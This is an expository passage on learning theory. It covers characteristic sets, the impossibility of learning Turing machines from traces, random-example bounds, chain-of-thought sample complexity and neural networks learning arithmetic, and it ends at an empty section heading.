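The search in identification by enumeration grows faster than exponentially with the size of the target machine. In the parity example, going from three working states to four multiplies the number of candidates by about 189,000. This growth increases the computation required, but the learner may need far fewer examples than there are candidates, because one example can rule out many candidates at once.

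### Characteristic sets

We can measure how much data a learner needs by the smallest number of well-chosen examples that would be enough. A characteristic set for a target is a finite set of examples from which the learner outputs a correct answer, and keeps doing so whatever further correct examples we add. Gold introduced the idea in 1978 for finite-state transducers, and *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* (de la Higuera, 1997) extended it to other classes.

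Suppose a learner outputs the smallest finite automaton that fits its data, and the target is the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. The five strings that L∗ queried for this target (the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11) form a characteristic set, because no one-state automaton fits them and the only two-state automaton that fits is the correct one.

We can build such a set of examples for any automaton. We take a string that leads to each state, add every extension of those strings by one symbol, and follow each of the resulting strings with endings that tell every pair of states apart. For 20 states and the symbols 0 and 1, this gives at most 41 strings with 19 endings each, or 779 examples, none longer than 38 symbols. These examples single out the right function among all automata with up to 20 states. Trying automata in order of size therefore needs little data here, although the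 search would never finish in practice.

Gold's standard for efficient learning requires the learner to run in time polynomial in the length of its data, and every target to have a characteristic set whose total length is polynomial in the size of the target. Gold proved that finite-state transducers meet this standard if every string can appear as an input. A later algorithm, RPNI, learns them in polynomial time by merging states whenever the result is consistent with the data.

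*Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2022) explains that a learner meeting this standard may still output a wrong hypothesis on arbitrarily large samples that lack the characteristic set, so the standard is not a worst-case guarantee.

De la Higuera proved that several other classes fail the standard, including context-free grammars and nondeterministic finite automata. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves from one state, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. For example, its first move could lead into any of four cycles, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, and each cycle could accept every string of a's whose length isn't a multiple of the cycle's length. With an accepting start state, this automaton has 18 states, and the shortest string it rejects has 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 210 letters.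 With four more cycles, of 11, 13, 17 and 19 states, it has 78 states and the shortest rejected string has 9,699,690 letters. Data that don't include a string at least that long also fit a one-state automaton that accepts everything.

### Machines that differ only on very long inputs

Papazov and Flammarion prove (Theorem 17) that no learner for Turing machines has characteristic sets whose total length stays within a computable bound, even if it receives traces. A bound is computable if an algorithm can calculate it from the target machine's table. For a machine with n states, n² and 2ⁿ are both computable bounds, and so are some far larger ones.

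The proof uses the fact that if two machines compute different functions, at least one example in their two characteristic sets must distinguish them. Otherwise, the two sets together would be correct data for both machines, and the learner would have to output one program that computes both functions. For instance, the five strings above also fit the target "the number of 1s is one more than a multiple of three", so the characteristic set for that target must include a string such as 111.

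For any Turing machine T and input w, Papazov and Flammarion construct two machines, Y and N. On an input of length ℓ, both run T on w for ℓ steps. If T has halted by then, Y outputs 1 and N outputs 0. Otherwise, both stop immediately, and their traces are identical.

If T never halts on w, Y and N have the same trace on every input. If T halts after h steps, they compute different functions, but they differ only on inputs of length h or more.

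Suppose some learner had characteristic sets within a computable bound. Given T and w, we could write out the tables of Y and N, calculate the bound for each, and call the larger one B. If T halts on w, one of the two characteristic sets contains an input on which Y and N differ. That input has at most B symbols, so T must halt within B steps. We could therefore decide whether T ever halts on w by running it for B steps. This would solve the halting problem, so no such learner exists.

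Even a tiny T can make the necessary input very long. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before it halts. If T is this machine, Y and N have identical traces on every input shorter than 47,176,870 symbols.

Characteristic sets exist for identification by enumeration, because one example is enough to rule out each wrong machine ahead of the target. But no algorithm can construct them from the target's table, since we could then construct the sets for Y and N and look for an input on which the two machines differ. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) proves that even characteristic sets of polynomial size are impossible to construct for a class of languages.

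Theorem 17 is consistent with Gold's result about transducers, even though learning from traces amounts to learning a transducer. Gold's result assumes that every string can appear as the transducer's input. In a trace, the input is the sequence of symbols that the machine reads, which depends on its earlier moves and writing. A short sequence might separate the transducers of Y and N, but neither machine reads that sequence while T is still running.

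Y and N both run in linear time, so knowing that the target is fast doesn't help. Replacing the traces with time-bound observations or plain input-output examples doesn't help either, because these contain less information.

The theorem is about learners that must handle every Turing machine, but a particular machine can still have a small characteristic set. For a learner that tries machines in order of size, the traces for 1011, 11 and 0, which contain ten steps in total, are a characteristic set for the parity machine.

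### Counting examples instead of symbols

Papazov and Flammarion question whether total length is the right measure. One long input is enough to distinguish Y from N, and if T takes exponentially long to halt, they think it unreasonable to penalise the learner for needing that input. They argue that the teacher should bear the burden of hard examples, and that a learner is efficient if it needs few examples, even if they are long.

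They prove that every total computable function can be computed by some machine that is learnable from finitely many traces. Before each step of the original computation, this machine writes a symbol reserved for the table entry that the step uses. Their learner repeatedly merges the pair of states whose observed continuations overlap most. It finds a correct controller once the traces have used every relevant entry, which takes at most one trace per entry. The parity machine's table has six entries, and the traces for 1011 and 0 together use all of them. But the reserved symbols nearly reveal the hidden states, and the same learner provably fails on some transducers.

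It remains open whether a polynomial-time learner can identify every computable function from traces with characteristic sets of polynomially many examples. Papazov and Flammarion call the choice between the two measures a long-standing question in grammatical inference, the study of learning grammars and automata from data. When Papazov and colleagues returned to Theorem 17 in 2026, they described it as ruling out polynomially many traces of polynomial length, which leaves open whether polynomially many longer traces would be enough.

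A measure that ignores the length of examples has a weakness, though. If the learner's running time only has to be polynomial in the length of its data, a single very long example gives it time for a very large search.

### Random examples

Characteristic sets are chosen to suit the target and the learner, whereas neural networks often train on random samples. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and colleagues ask how many random examples exact learning requires. They argue that AI systems need exact learning to reason deductively without errors. Their main cases are yes-or-no rules on inputs of a fixed length, for which the halting problem does not arise.

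Suppose a learner has to identify one rule from a known class. Any two different rules in the class disagree on a random input with some probability. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. György and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that with fewer than 1/(2p) independent examples, every learner fails with probability at least 1/4 on at least one rule in the class.

For example, let each input be a pair of 10-bit numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1,023. One rule outputs yes if a > b, and the other outputs yes if a ≥ b. They differ only on ties, which make up 1,024 of the 1,048,576 pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, the probability p of drawing a tie is 1/1,024, so 1/(2p) is 512.

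The probability that n examples contain no tie is (1 − 1/1,024)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − n/1,024. This is more than 1/2 if n is below 512. Without a tie, both rules produce the same data, so the learner gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. Its two failure probabilities therefore add up to more than 1/2, and at least one of them is more than 1/4. (With 511 examples, the chance of seeing no tie is about 61%, so the learner fails on one of the rules at least 30% of the time.)

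| Bits in each number | Accuracy of the wrong rule | Random examples needed to escape the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 512 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 524,288 |
| 32 | over 99.9999999% | about 2.1 billion |

Each added bit doubles the number of examples needed for exactness and halves the wrong rule's error. A learner that only has to be right on most random pairs can ignore the difference between the rules.

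Both rules are linear classifiers, which multiply each input bit by a weight, add up the results and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold. The bits of a have the weights 512, 256, …, 1 and the bits of b have the same weights with minus signs, so the total is a − b. The threshold is 0 for a ≥ b and 1 for a > b. György and colleagues chose this example because each answer occurs about half the time. In their simpler example, one rule always answers no and the other answers yes only when every bit is 0, so the learner would see only the answer no for a very long time.

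For comparison, about d² random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the error of a linear classifier on d bits below 1/d with high probability, whatever the distribution of inputs.

The bound in Theorem 3.2 can't be much improved. If the class contains M rules, a learner that outputs any rule consistent with (1/p) · ln(M/δ) examples is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ. For the two comparison rules and a failure probability of 5%, this comes to 3,778 examples.

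### Networks that start without a preference

Theorem 3.2 guarantees failure on some rule, but that rule may not be the target. For example, a learner that always outputs "a ≥ b" needs no data if that is the target. György and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for symmetric learners (Theorem 3.3). A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming its training data transforms what it learns in the same way.

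Multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered neural network, have two such symmetries when they start from suitable random weights and train by gradient descent. Reordering the input bits the same way in every example reorders them the same way in the learned function, and flipping every answer in the data flips the network's answers. Because the starting weights are random, these symmetries apply to the probabilities of the possible learned functions.

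Suppose a perceptron trains on random examples of a ≥ b, such as (700, 300) with the answer yes. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answer gives (300, 700) with the answer no. Doing this to every example produces data for a > b, since "not b ≥ a" means the same as "a > b". The network is therefore as likely to fail on one rule as on the other. With fewer than 512 examples, the probability of failure is at least 1/4 for one of the rules, and therefore for both.

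György and colleagues state that a similar result holds for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer distinguishes positions in its input, so we can't freely swap the two numbers. But before training, it treats the symbols 0 and 1 alike. Swapping these symbols turns every number x into 1,023 − x, which reverses the order of a and b. If we also flip each answer, a ≥ b again becomes a > b.

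In general, some of the symmetries turn the target into a different rule, and p is the smallest probability of disagreement between the target and any such rule. The theorem assumes that the network starts with no relevant preference. A language model already trained on ordinary text does not treat 0 and 1 alike, so the theorem sets no such minimum for teaching it a new task.

*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) also uses a symmetry to prove a lower bound for neural networks learning one fixed function. The bound applies even to weak learning, which only requires doing somewhat better than guessing.

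### Examples chosen for the learner

If a learner only has to choose between a > b and a ≥ b, one example, such as the pair (5, 5), is enough. More generally, György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, some teaching set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes a maximum-margin classifier output exactly that rule. This classifier places the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

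To find the teaching set, we start with the maximum-margin classifier for all possible inputs, which classifies every input correctly. The differences between the yes and no inputs nearest to its boundary determine its weights. By Carathéodory's theorem, we need at most d + 1 of these differences, each of which involves two examples.

For two 10-bit numbers, d is 20 and the limit is 42 examples. For the rule a ≥ b, these 21 are enough:

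| Answer | Pairs (a, b) |
|---|---|
| yes | (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 3), (7, 7), …, (1023, 1023) |
| no | (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 4), (7, 8), …, (511, 512) |

The maximum-margin classifier for these examples outputs yes when 2(a − b) + 1 is positive. This is correct for all 1,048,576 pairs. No other pair lies closer to the boundary than these examples, so adding more correct examples doesn't move the boundary. The teaching set is therefore also a characteristic set for this learner.

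A small teaching set that works for one learner may be of little use to another. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to do very poorly with so few examples. They also warn that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to calculate.

For linear classifiers, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution if it uses cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. But in György and colleagues' simulations of the comparison task, it reached exactness slowly even with a good teaching set. When they drew random examples from the inputs nearest the boundary, the number of examples the maximum-margin classifier needed for exactness grew exponentially with the number of bits.

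György and colleagues cite Guy Van den Broeck's finding that a transformer whose initial weights solve a logic problem exactly can lose that exactness when it trains on instances of the same problem. They explain this by analogy with the comparison task, where training moves the weights towards the maximum-margin solution for the data. That solution is usually inexact unless the dataset is very large or carefully chosen.

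### Random examples with visible steps

The argument behind Theorem 3.2 also works for traces if we let p be the probability that two machines' traces differ. Whether traces reduce the number of random examples needed therefore depends on what they show.

A machine can compare a and b bit by bit from the right. It keeps a provisional answer, changing it to yes when a has the larger bit and to no when b does. The machine for a ≥ b starts with yes, and the machine for a > b starts with no.

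If the provisional answer stays in the machine's hidden state until the end, the two machines have identical traces unless a = b, so the probability p is still 1/1,024 and the traces don't help. But if the machines write down the provisional answer after each pair of bits, their traces differ whenever the last bits of a and b are equal, which happens half the time. After ten random traces, the probability that the learner still can't distinguish the rules is 1/1,024. With final answers alone, getting the probability that low takes about 7,100 random examples.

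## Proofs comparing worked steps with final answers as training data

Since 2023, researchers have also compared visible steps with final answers as training data for language models that write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework that most of this work uses. A next-token rule takes a string and outputs one more symbol, called a token. The model adds this token to the string and repeats the process until it has produced T tokens, the last of which is the answer. Training examples show the prompt with either all T tokens or only the answer. In both cases, the learner has to meet the PAC standard for predicting answers.

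### One hard problem or many easy ones

Suppose each candidate rule picks some of the last five symbols and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. There are 32 such rules. The target rule picks the last symbol and the fifth from the end. Given the prompt 10000, it produces the tokens 1, 1, 1, 1, and the fourth token is the answer. A learner that sees every token can work out most of the rule from this one example.

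| Step | Last five symbols | Next token | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | the rule uses the fifth symbol from the end |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | it uses the last symbol |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | it doesn't use the second from the end |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | it doesn't use the third from the end |

Only two of the 32 rules remain. The answer alone would leave eight.

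Learning from worked steps is also computationally easier than learning from final answers. Each visible step gives a linear equation for the unknown choices, and a computer can solve such equations quickly even for thousands of symbols. Without the steps, each answer gives only one equation, which multiplies unknown choices together because each hidden token affects later ones.

A set of m chains, each with T steps, provides m · T one-step examples of a single rule, so 1,000 chains of 100 steps provide 100,000 examples. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning from complete chains is efficient if the class of rules isn't too large and an efficient method can find a rule that fits any given set of one-step examples.

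### Using the same rule at every step

Eran Malach started this line of work in 2023 with *Auto-regressive next-token predictors are universal learners*, which showed that very simple predictors can learn complex computations efficiently if the training data include the intermediate steps. But Malach's model could use a different predictor at each step, so a chain of 1,000 steps might require the learner to find 1,000 predictors. The amount of data needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

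A language model uses the same weights for every token. Joshi and colleagues therefore require the same rule at every step, and measure the class of possible rules by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every combination of yes and no answers is produced by some rule in the class. For linear classifiers on d bits, it is d + 1. Ordinary PAC learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

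If d is now the VC dimension of the next-token rules, learning from final answers alone takes at most about d · T examples, and some classes need that many. With the full worked steps, about d · log T examples are enough.

A class of rules, each with its own secret 99-bit string, shows where the factor T comes from. Whatever the prompt, a rule first writes out its secret string. Its 100th token is then the bit of that string at the position given in the prompt. One example with full steps reveals the whole string, while a final answer reveals only one bit, so the learner needs at least 99 answers to see every bit. The next-token rules still have a VC dimension of only 1 if each rule outputs 0 on strings that don't fit its secret.

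For a finite class of M rules, the length of the chain doesn't matter even when the learner sees only answers. Joshi and colleagues prove that

(2/ε) · (ln M + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They apply this to Turing machines with S states, for which there are (6S)^(3S) possible tables. With 15 states, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 41,100 examples, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a billion.

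Answers alone therefore contain enough information, but the learner still has to find a table that fits them among about 10⁸⁸ candidates. With full steps, it can simply copy the table entries it sees. (This is easier than learning from the traces in Papazov and Flammarion's theorem, because here each token also shows the machine's state.)

### Does a longer chain need more data?

Three results from 2026 show that longer chains need not require more training data when the learner sees full steps. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 tokens would be entirely right only 37% of the time, but the tokens all come from one rule, so their errors need not be independent.

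In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the factor log T. Their bound instead contains a second measure of the class, d*, which can be exponentially larger than d. They also proved that with answers alone, almost any natural rate of growth in T between constant and linear, including log T and √T, occurs for some class.

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then proved that learning to reproduce whole chains takes at most a constant factor more examples than the worst-case bound for learning a single next token. However, Li's learner is impractical because, for every new prompt, it has to build a graph of all the chains that the candidate rules could generate on that prompt and the training prompts.

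*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a much simpler learner for a two-token vocabulary. It draws several random samples from the training data, finds a rule that fits each sample, and chooses every token by majority vote among the rules. A single rule that fits the data may still go wrong somewhere in a long chain, but different rules tend to go wrong at different steps, so the majority is usually right at every step. For 95% confidence, the method uses 16 rules for chains of 1,000 tokens and 26 for chains of a million.

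The table gives the bounds for two tokens, leaving out the factors for accuracy and confidence.

| Result | Training data | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | answers | d · T |
| Joshi and colleagues | full steps | d · log T |
| Hanneke and colleagues | full steps | d · d*, up to logarithmic factors |
| Li, Altabaa and colleagues | full steps | d |

### What a single neuron can compute and learn

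In October 2026, Magen, Joshi and Vardi showed in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* how simple the next-token rule can be. Their rule is a single artificial neuron, a linear classifier that takes the most recent tokens as input and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The neuron's dimension is its number of weights.

A threshold circuit connects many such neurons, called gates, each with its own weights. For any circuit with s gates and n input bits, a single neuron of dimension O(ns + s²) can produce the circuit's output in O(s²) steps, where O means "at most a constant multiple of". Before the neuron starts, a fixed procedure spaces out the input bits with zeros. An earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues had bounds that grew like s^L for a circuit with L layers. With 100 gates in 10 layers, s^L is 10²⁰, while s² is 10,000.

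The main difficulty is that the neuron has the same weights at every step. It always multiplies the token from two steps ago by the same number, whichever gate that token represents. Suppose the neuron computes gates A, B and C at steps 1, 2 and 3. The connections from A to B and from B to C both span one step, so they must share a weight. If the neuron computes the gates at steps 1, 2 and 4 instead, the gaps between them are 1, 2 and 3, and every connection has its own weight. The neuron outputs 0 at the unused step.

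Sets of numbers whose gaps all differ are called Sidon sets. A method that Paul Erdős and Pál Turán published in 1941 for constructing them gives a schedule for s gates within O(s²) steps. Magen and colleagues also prove that any simulation that uses the circuit's connections in this direct way needs at least 4,951 steps for some 100-gate circuits.

Circuits can imitate any polynomial-time Turing machine on inputs of a fixed length, so a single neuron can too. This neuron can also be learned efficiently from complete chains of steps, because each visible token gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. With high probability, a neuron learned from polynomially many such chains predicts the machine's answers on most inputs.

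The worked steps must be the neuron's own chains, with every gate's value at its scheduled step. An ordinary written solution doesn't have this structure, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Magen and colleagues therefore suggest designing the steps together with the model that learns from them.

### Why answers alone can be too hard to learn from

Magen and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these neurons from prompts and answers alone.

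A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since no known efficient method for ordinary computers recovers the primes from their product. More precisely, every efficient algorithm given the function's output for a random input must have only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Private-key encryption and digital signatures depend on them, so assuming they exist is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The earlier hardness proof by Joshi and colleagues needed a stronger assumption, which would follow, for example, from the security of RSA encryption.

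The new proof uses a known way to turn a one-way function into a family of pseudorandom functions. A secret key selects one function from the family. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its values from coin flips.

If an efficient learner could predict such a function from examples, we could train it on some of the values and test it on new ones. It would predict real coin flips correctly about half the time and the pseudorandom function noticeably more often. This would distinguish the two, which is impossible. Every function in the family has a small circuit that a single neuron can simulate, so an efficient learner for these neurons can't exist either.

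For a family with 128-bit keys, the bound for finite classes implies that about 18,300 answers are enough to learn the function to within 1% error with 95% probability. But the learner would have to search through up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. With the neuron's full steps, it could learn the same function by linear programming, because the steps reveal intermediate values that encryption normally hides.

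This obstacle differs from the one in Gold's theorem, where the learner faces every total computable function and unlimited time doesn't help. Here the input length and the number of steps are fixed, so every candidate halts, and a learner with unlimited time could succeed from answers alone. The successful learners in this framework meet only the PAC standard, which is weaker than Gold's. Joshi and colleagues leave length generalization, or correctness on inputs longer than those in training, as an open question.

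The hardness proof shows that every efficient learner fails on some functions in a class. It doesn't also show that addition or any other everyday task is hard to learn from final answers.

### Rewarding every step or only the result

Another way to use steps is to grade them. In process supervision, the learner receives a reward for each step of an attempted solution, while in outcome supervision it receives one total reward for the attempt. The learner sees the steps in both cases, so outcome supervision leaves out much less than training data that contain only prompts and answers.

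*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the learner works from previously recorded attempts and considers a class of reward functions that includes the true one. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the recorded attempts cover all the actions that the strategies under consideration might take.

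The coverage number C measures this last condition. It is the largest factor by which any of these strategies would take some action in some state more often than the recorded attempts do. For attempts of H steps, reward estimates accurate to within ε need a number of attempts proportional to at most

H³ · C · ln(|R|/δ) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of reward functions in the class. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies this bound by eight if C stays the same.

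The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then passes them to any algorithm designed for process supervision. These step rewards can have large errors and still give the right totals if they are too high before some state and too low after it. But when the recorded attempts reach that state by several routes and continue from it in several ways, the totals have to be right for every combination. The error must then be about the same for all the routes, and the opposite error about the same for all the continuations, so the errors don't change which route or continuation looks best.

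For example, suppose a game has 20 moves with two options each, and the state is only the move number. Random play chooses each option half the time, so C is 2. But any particular sequence of 20 moves has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance. Simpler analyses of outcome supervision depend on how well the data cover whole sequences, so their bounds contain a factor of 1,048,576.

This improvement disappears for a language model if we treat each token as an action. The state is then the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then amounts to coverage of whole sequences. With 20 tokens and two options for each, C would be 1,048,576 instead of 2.

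If the learner can restart an attempt from any step, it can also create step rewards from final results by completing the attempt many times from that step and averaging the results. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each action by its advantage, which is how much it improves on the average result from the same state, leaves the best strategy unchanged. Rewarding the average result itself can fail, because adding it up over many steps counts the same eventual success repeatedly. In one problem they construct, the resulting strategy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward.

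Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect data by choosing their own actions. They assume that some fixed distribution of states and actions would cover all the strategies under consideration, and that the learner's classes of value and reward functions are rich enough. Under these conditions, their bound for outcome rewards is at most about H times the bound for a standard algorithm that uses step rewards.

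Without good coverage, the difference can be exponential, even for attempts of only two steps. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which the step rewards follow a simple formula with d unknown parameters. A learner that sees both rewards can find a strategy within ε of the best from about d²/ε² attempts. A learner that sees only their sum needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, because learning from the sum is as hard as a known search problem in which almost all actions earn the same reward.

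## Training experiments with answers and with traces

Most of the learners in these proofs are far too slow to run, or have the algorithm's structure built in. In more practical experiments, researchers train a neural network on short problems and test it on longer ones to find out whether it has learned a procedure or only a pattern that holds for short inputs. A run of right answers can't prove that the network is exact, although one wrong answer proves that it isn't.

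### Networks that receive only answers

Papazov and colleagues cite *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022) as showing that transformers and recurrent networks trained on input-output examples generalize only to inputs slightly longer than those in training. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next.

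An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done much better. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it to add and multiply binary numbers in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. It stores the whole problem in a grid of cells, each of which holds 24 numbers. In every round it updates all the cells at once with the same rule, and each update depends only on nearby cells. For an input of n symbols, it runs n rounds and then reads off the answer.

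The training data were about 200,000 random problems, with their answers, on numbers of up to 20 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU with two recurrent networks. One was an LSTM with attention, and the other had an added stack, which is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The table gives the share of additions in which every bit was right.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
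|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers, 100 times as long as those it was trained on, without an error. The LSTM couldn't learn to multiply even 20-bit numbers.

These are the best results from 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights. Usually only a few of the 729 Neural GPUs worked without error at 2,000 bits, though many more did at 200. The networks also trained on a curriculum, mostly moving on to longer numbers only after mastering shorter ones.

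All of this is consistent with Gold's theorem, because a Neural GPU stops after n rounds whatever its weights are, so it computes only functions whose time limit has a known form.

### Long carries

Kaiser and Sutskever tested their model on random numbers, whose sums rarely contain long carries. In the binary sum 01111 + 00001, the carry from the last column passes through three more columns before it stops. Each additional column halves the chance that a random sum contains such a carry at a given place, so carries through more than about 20 columns almost never appear in tests.

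Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested these sums. Their networks were right on more than 99% of random sums with much longer numbers than in training, but typically failed when a carry passed through more than 20 bits. In decimal addition, most became unreliable when a carry passed through more than six digits. Even when the training data included long carries, networks trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

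Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 random starts. In 94% of cases, the error rate passed 50% at carries of seven to nine digits. In another 5.5%, it didn't pass 50% until at least 33 digits, and the best network reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding one that could handle 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

Networks trained to multiply had similar gaps. One made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit multiplications and could calculate 2 × 2, but got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written in this way. By the PAC standard, these networks had learned arithmetic very well, because such inputs hardly ever occur in a random sample.

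Neural networks had difficulty learning decimal multiplication from answers. Price and colleagues succeeded reliably only when they first trained the networks in two smaller bases. The best order was base 2, then base 4, then base 10, and it worked even for the smallest of the three network sizes they compared. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes a modified network that received each decimal digit as four bits. After training on five-digit numbers, the networks from two of five runs multiplied 50-digit numbers with an error rate below 1%.

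### The same logic problems with and without steps

György and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on the same logic problems, once with only the answers and once with written reasoning steps. Keeping the kind of network the same makes it possible to see how much the training data matter, which comparisons between different networks can't show.

Each problem consists of some facts, some if-then rules and a question. For example, a problem could give the fact "wet", the rules "if wet then cold" and "if cold and tired then ill", and the question "ill?". The answer is no, because nothing establishes "tired". Each step of a reasoning trace applies one rule, states the new fact and lists all the facts known so far. The trace ends when the statement in question is proved or no rule yields anything new. The problems had up to 40 rules and needed up to six steps.

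György and colleagues generated problems in two ways. In the rule-priority method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out what was true. In the label-priority method, they first chose what was true and then drew facts and rules that agreed with it. Honghua Zhang and colleagues had found that a transformer trained on answers to problems from one method could be almost perfect on new problems from that method and still do badly on problems from the other.

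The networks in this experiment trained only on rule-priority problems. Training on traces gave an accuracy of 1.0 on new rule-priority problems and 0.999 on label-priority problems. Training on answers alone gave much lower accuracy on both. The errors on label-priority problems show that the network trained on traces wasn't exact, and its perfect score on rule-priority problems doesn't prove that it was exact on those. György and colleagues tested on 2,048 problems, and a network that is wrong on one problem in a thousand has a 13% chance of getting that many random problems right.

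A network trained on traces also writes out the steps during the test, so it does more computation before answering. The network trained only on answers has to fit up to six deductions into a single pass through its ten layers. György and colleagues attribute the improvement to this difference, since with traces the network only has to learn to perform one deduction at a time.

### Transformers that copy and edit a tape

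A written step can also contain a complete copy of the working memory. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained transformers to solve problems by repeatedly copying a line of text with small changes, much as a Turing machine changes its tape. In their format for addition, letters mark the digits in the current column ("a" for 0, "b" for 1 and so on), and brackets contain the carry and the result so far.

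| Line of text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 47+25 | the problem |
| 4h+2f(1,2) | 7 + 5 = 12, so carry 1 and write 2 |
| e+c(0,72) | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so carry 0 and put 7 in front of the 2 |
| 72 | the answer |

Each line of the trace contains everything the network needs to write the next line. These traces have no hidden state, so they contain more than those of Papazov and colleagues.

The transformers had 150 million parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. On 100-digit numbers, they correctly answered 98% of additions, 97.1% of multiplications by a one-digit number and 96.8% of multiplications by a three-digit number. Results for long numbers varied considerably between training runs.

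The traces were only part of the reason for this success. Earlier studies had found that written steps alone did little to help transformers handle longer inputs. Hou and colleagues combined the steps with a method called Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some parts of the network to the last few symbols and lets others use the whole text. This method had already helped transformers copy long texts, and writing out the steps is mostly copying.

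In one of their tasks, the network had to carry out gradient descent on a small regression problem, with up to 50 data points in training. When trained with written steps, it was right within a small tolerance more than 95% of the time on problems with 80 data points. It did much worse when trained to output the result immediately.

Hou and colleagues also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines with five states and 15 symbols. Given a tape and the machine's state, the network had to write the tape and state after one step. It was almost always right on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. They didn't test whether the network could run these machines for many steps, and they point out that errors might accumulate.

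Other researchers have got similar or better results on addition by labelling or reordering the digits to suit the task. Papazov and colleagues report that one such transformer, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, correctly added 100-digit numbers more than 98% of the time. Another generalized from 160 digits in training to 500.

### Training on the rules one at a time

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that, under special conditions, gradient descent can train neural networks to execute algorithms exactly. The training examples are individual rules instead of complete problems. For binary addition, one rule might be "if both bits in the third column are 1, produce a carry there". Learning to add 10-bit numbers takes 40 such examples, although there are 1,048,576 possible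 pairs of numbers.

To add two numbers, the network applies its rules to all columns at once, rounds the result to 0s and 1s, and uses that as its next input. Adding 10-bit numbers takes at most 20 iterations.

The proof concerns networks with a single hidden layer, in the limit as that layer becomes infinitely wide. After training, the average output of such networks is a weighted sum of the outputs in the training examples. Back de Luca and colleagues encode the rules as vectors at right angles to one another, which keeps interference between them small. Rules that match the current input get positive weights, and the others get zero or slightly negative weights. As long as few non-matching rules affect the same output bit, the sum is positive exactly where the correct bit is 1.

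Individual networks differ randomly from this average, so the method trains many networks and averages their outputs. The number of networks needed for an exact result with high probability grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The theorem also covers multiplication and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which can express any program on its own.

Back de Luca and colleagues checked the average output for addition and multiplication by calculation, but they trained networks only to rearrange the bits of a number. The guarantee holds only for a fixed amount of memory, so longer numbers require a larger network and new training. Most importantly, a person has already divided the algorithm into its smallest rules, so the network doesn't have to discover them.

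### A controller on an unlimited grid

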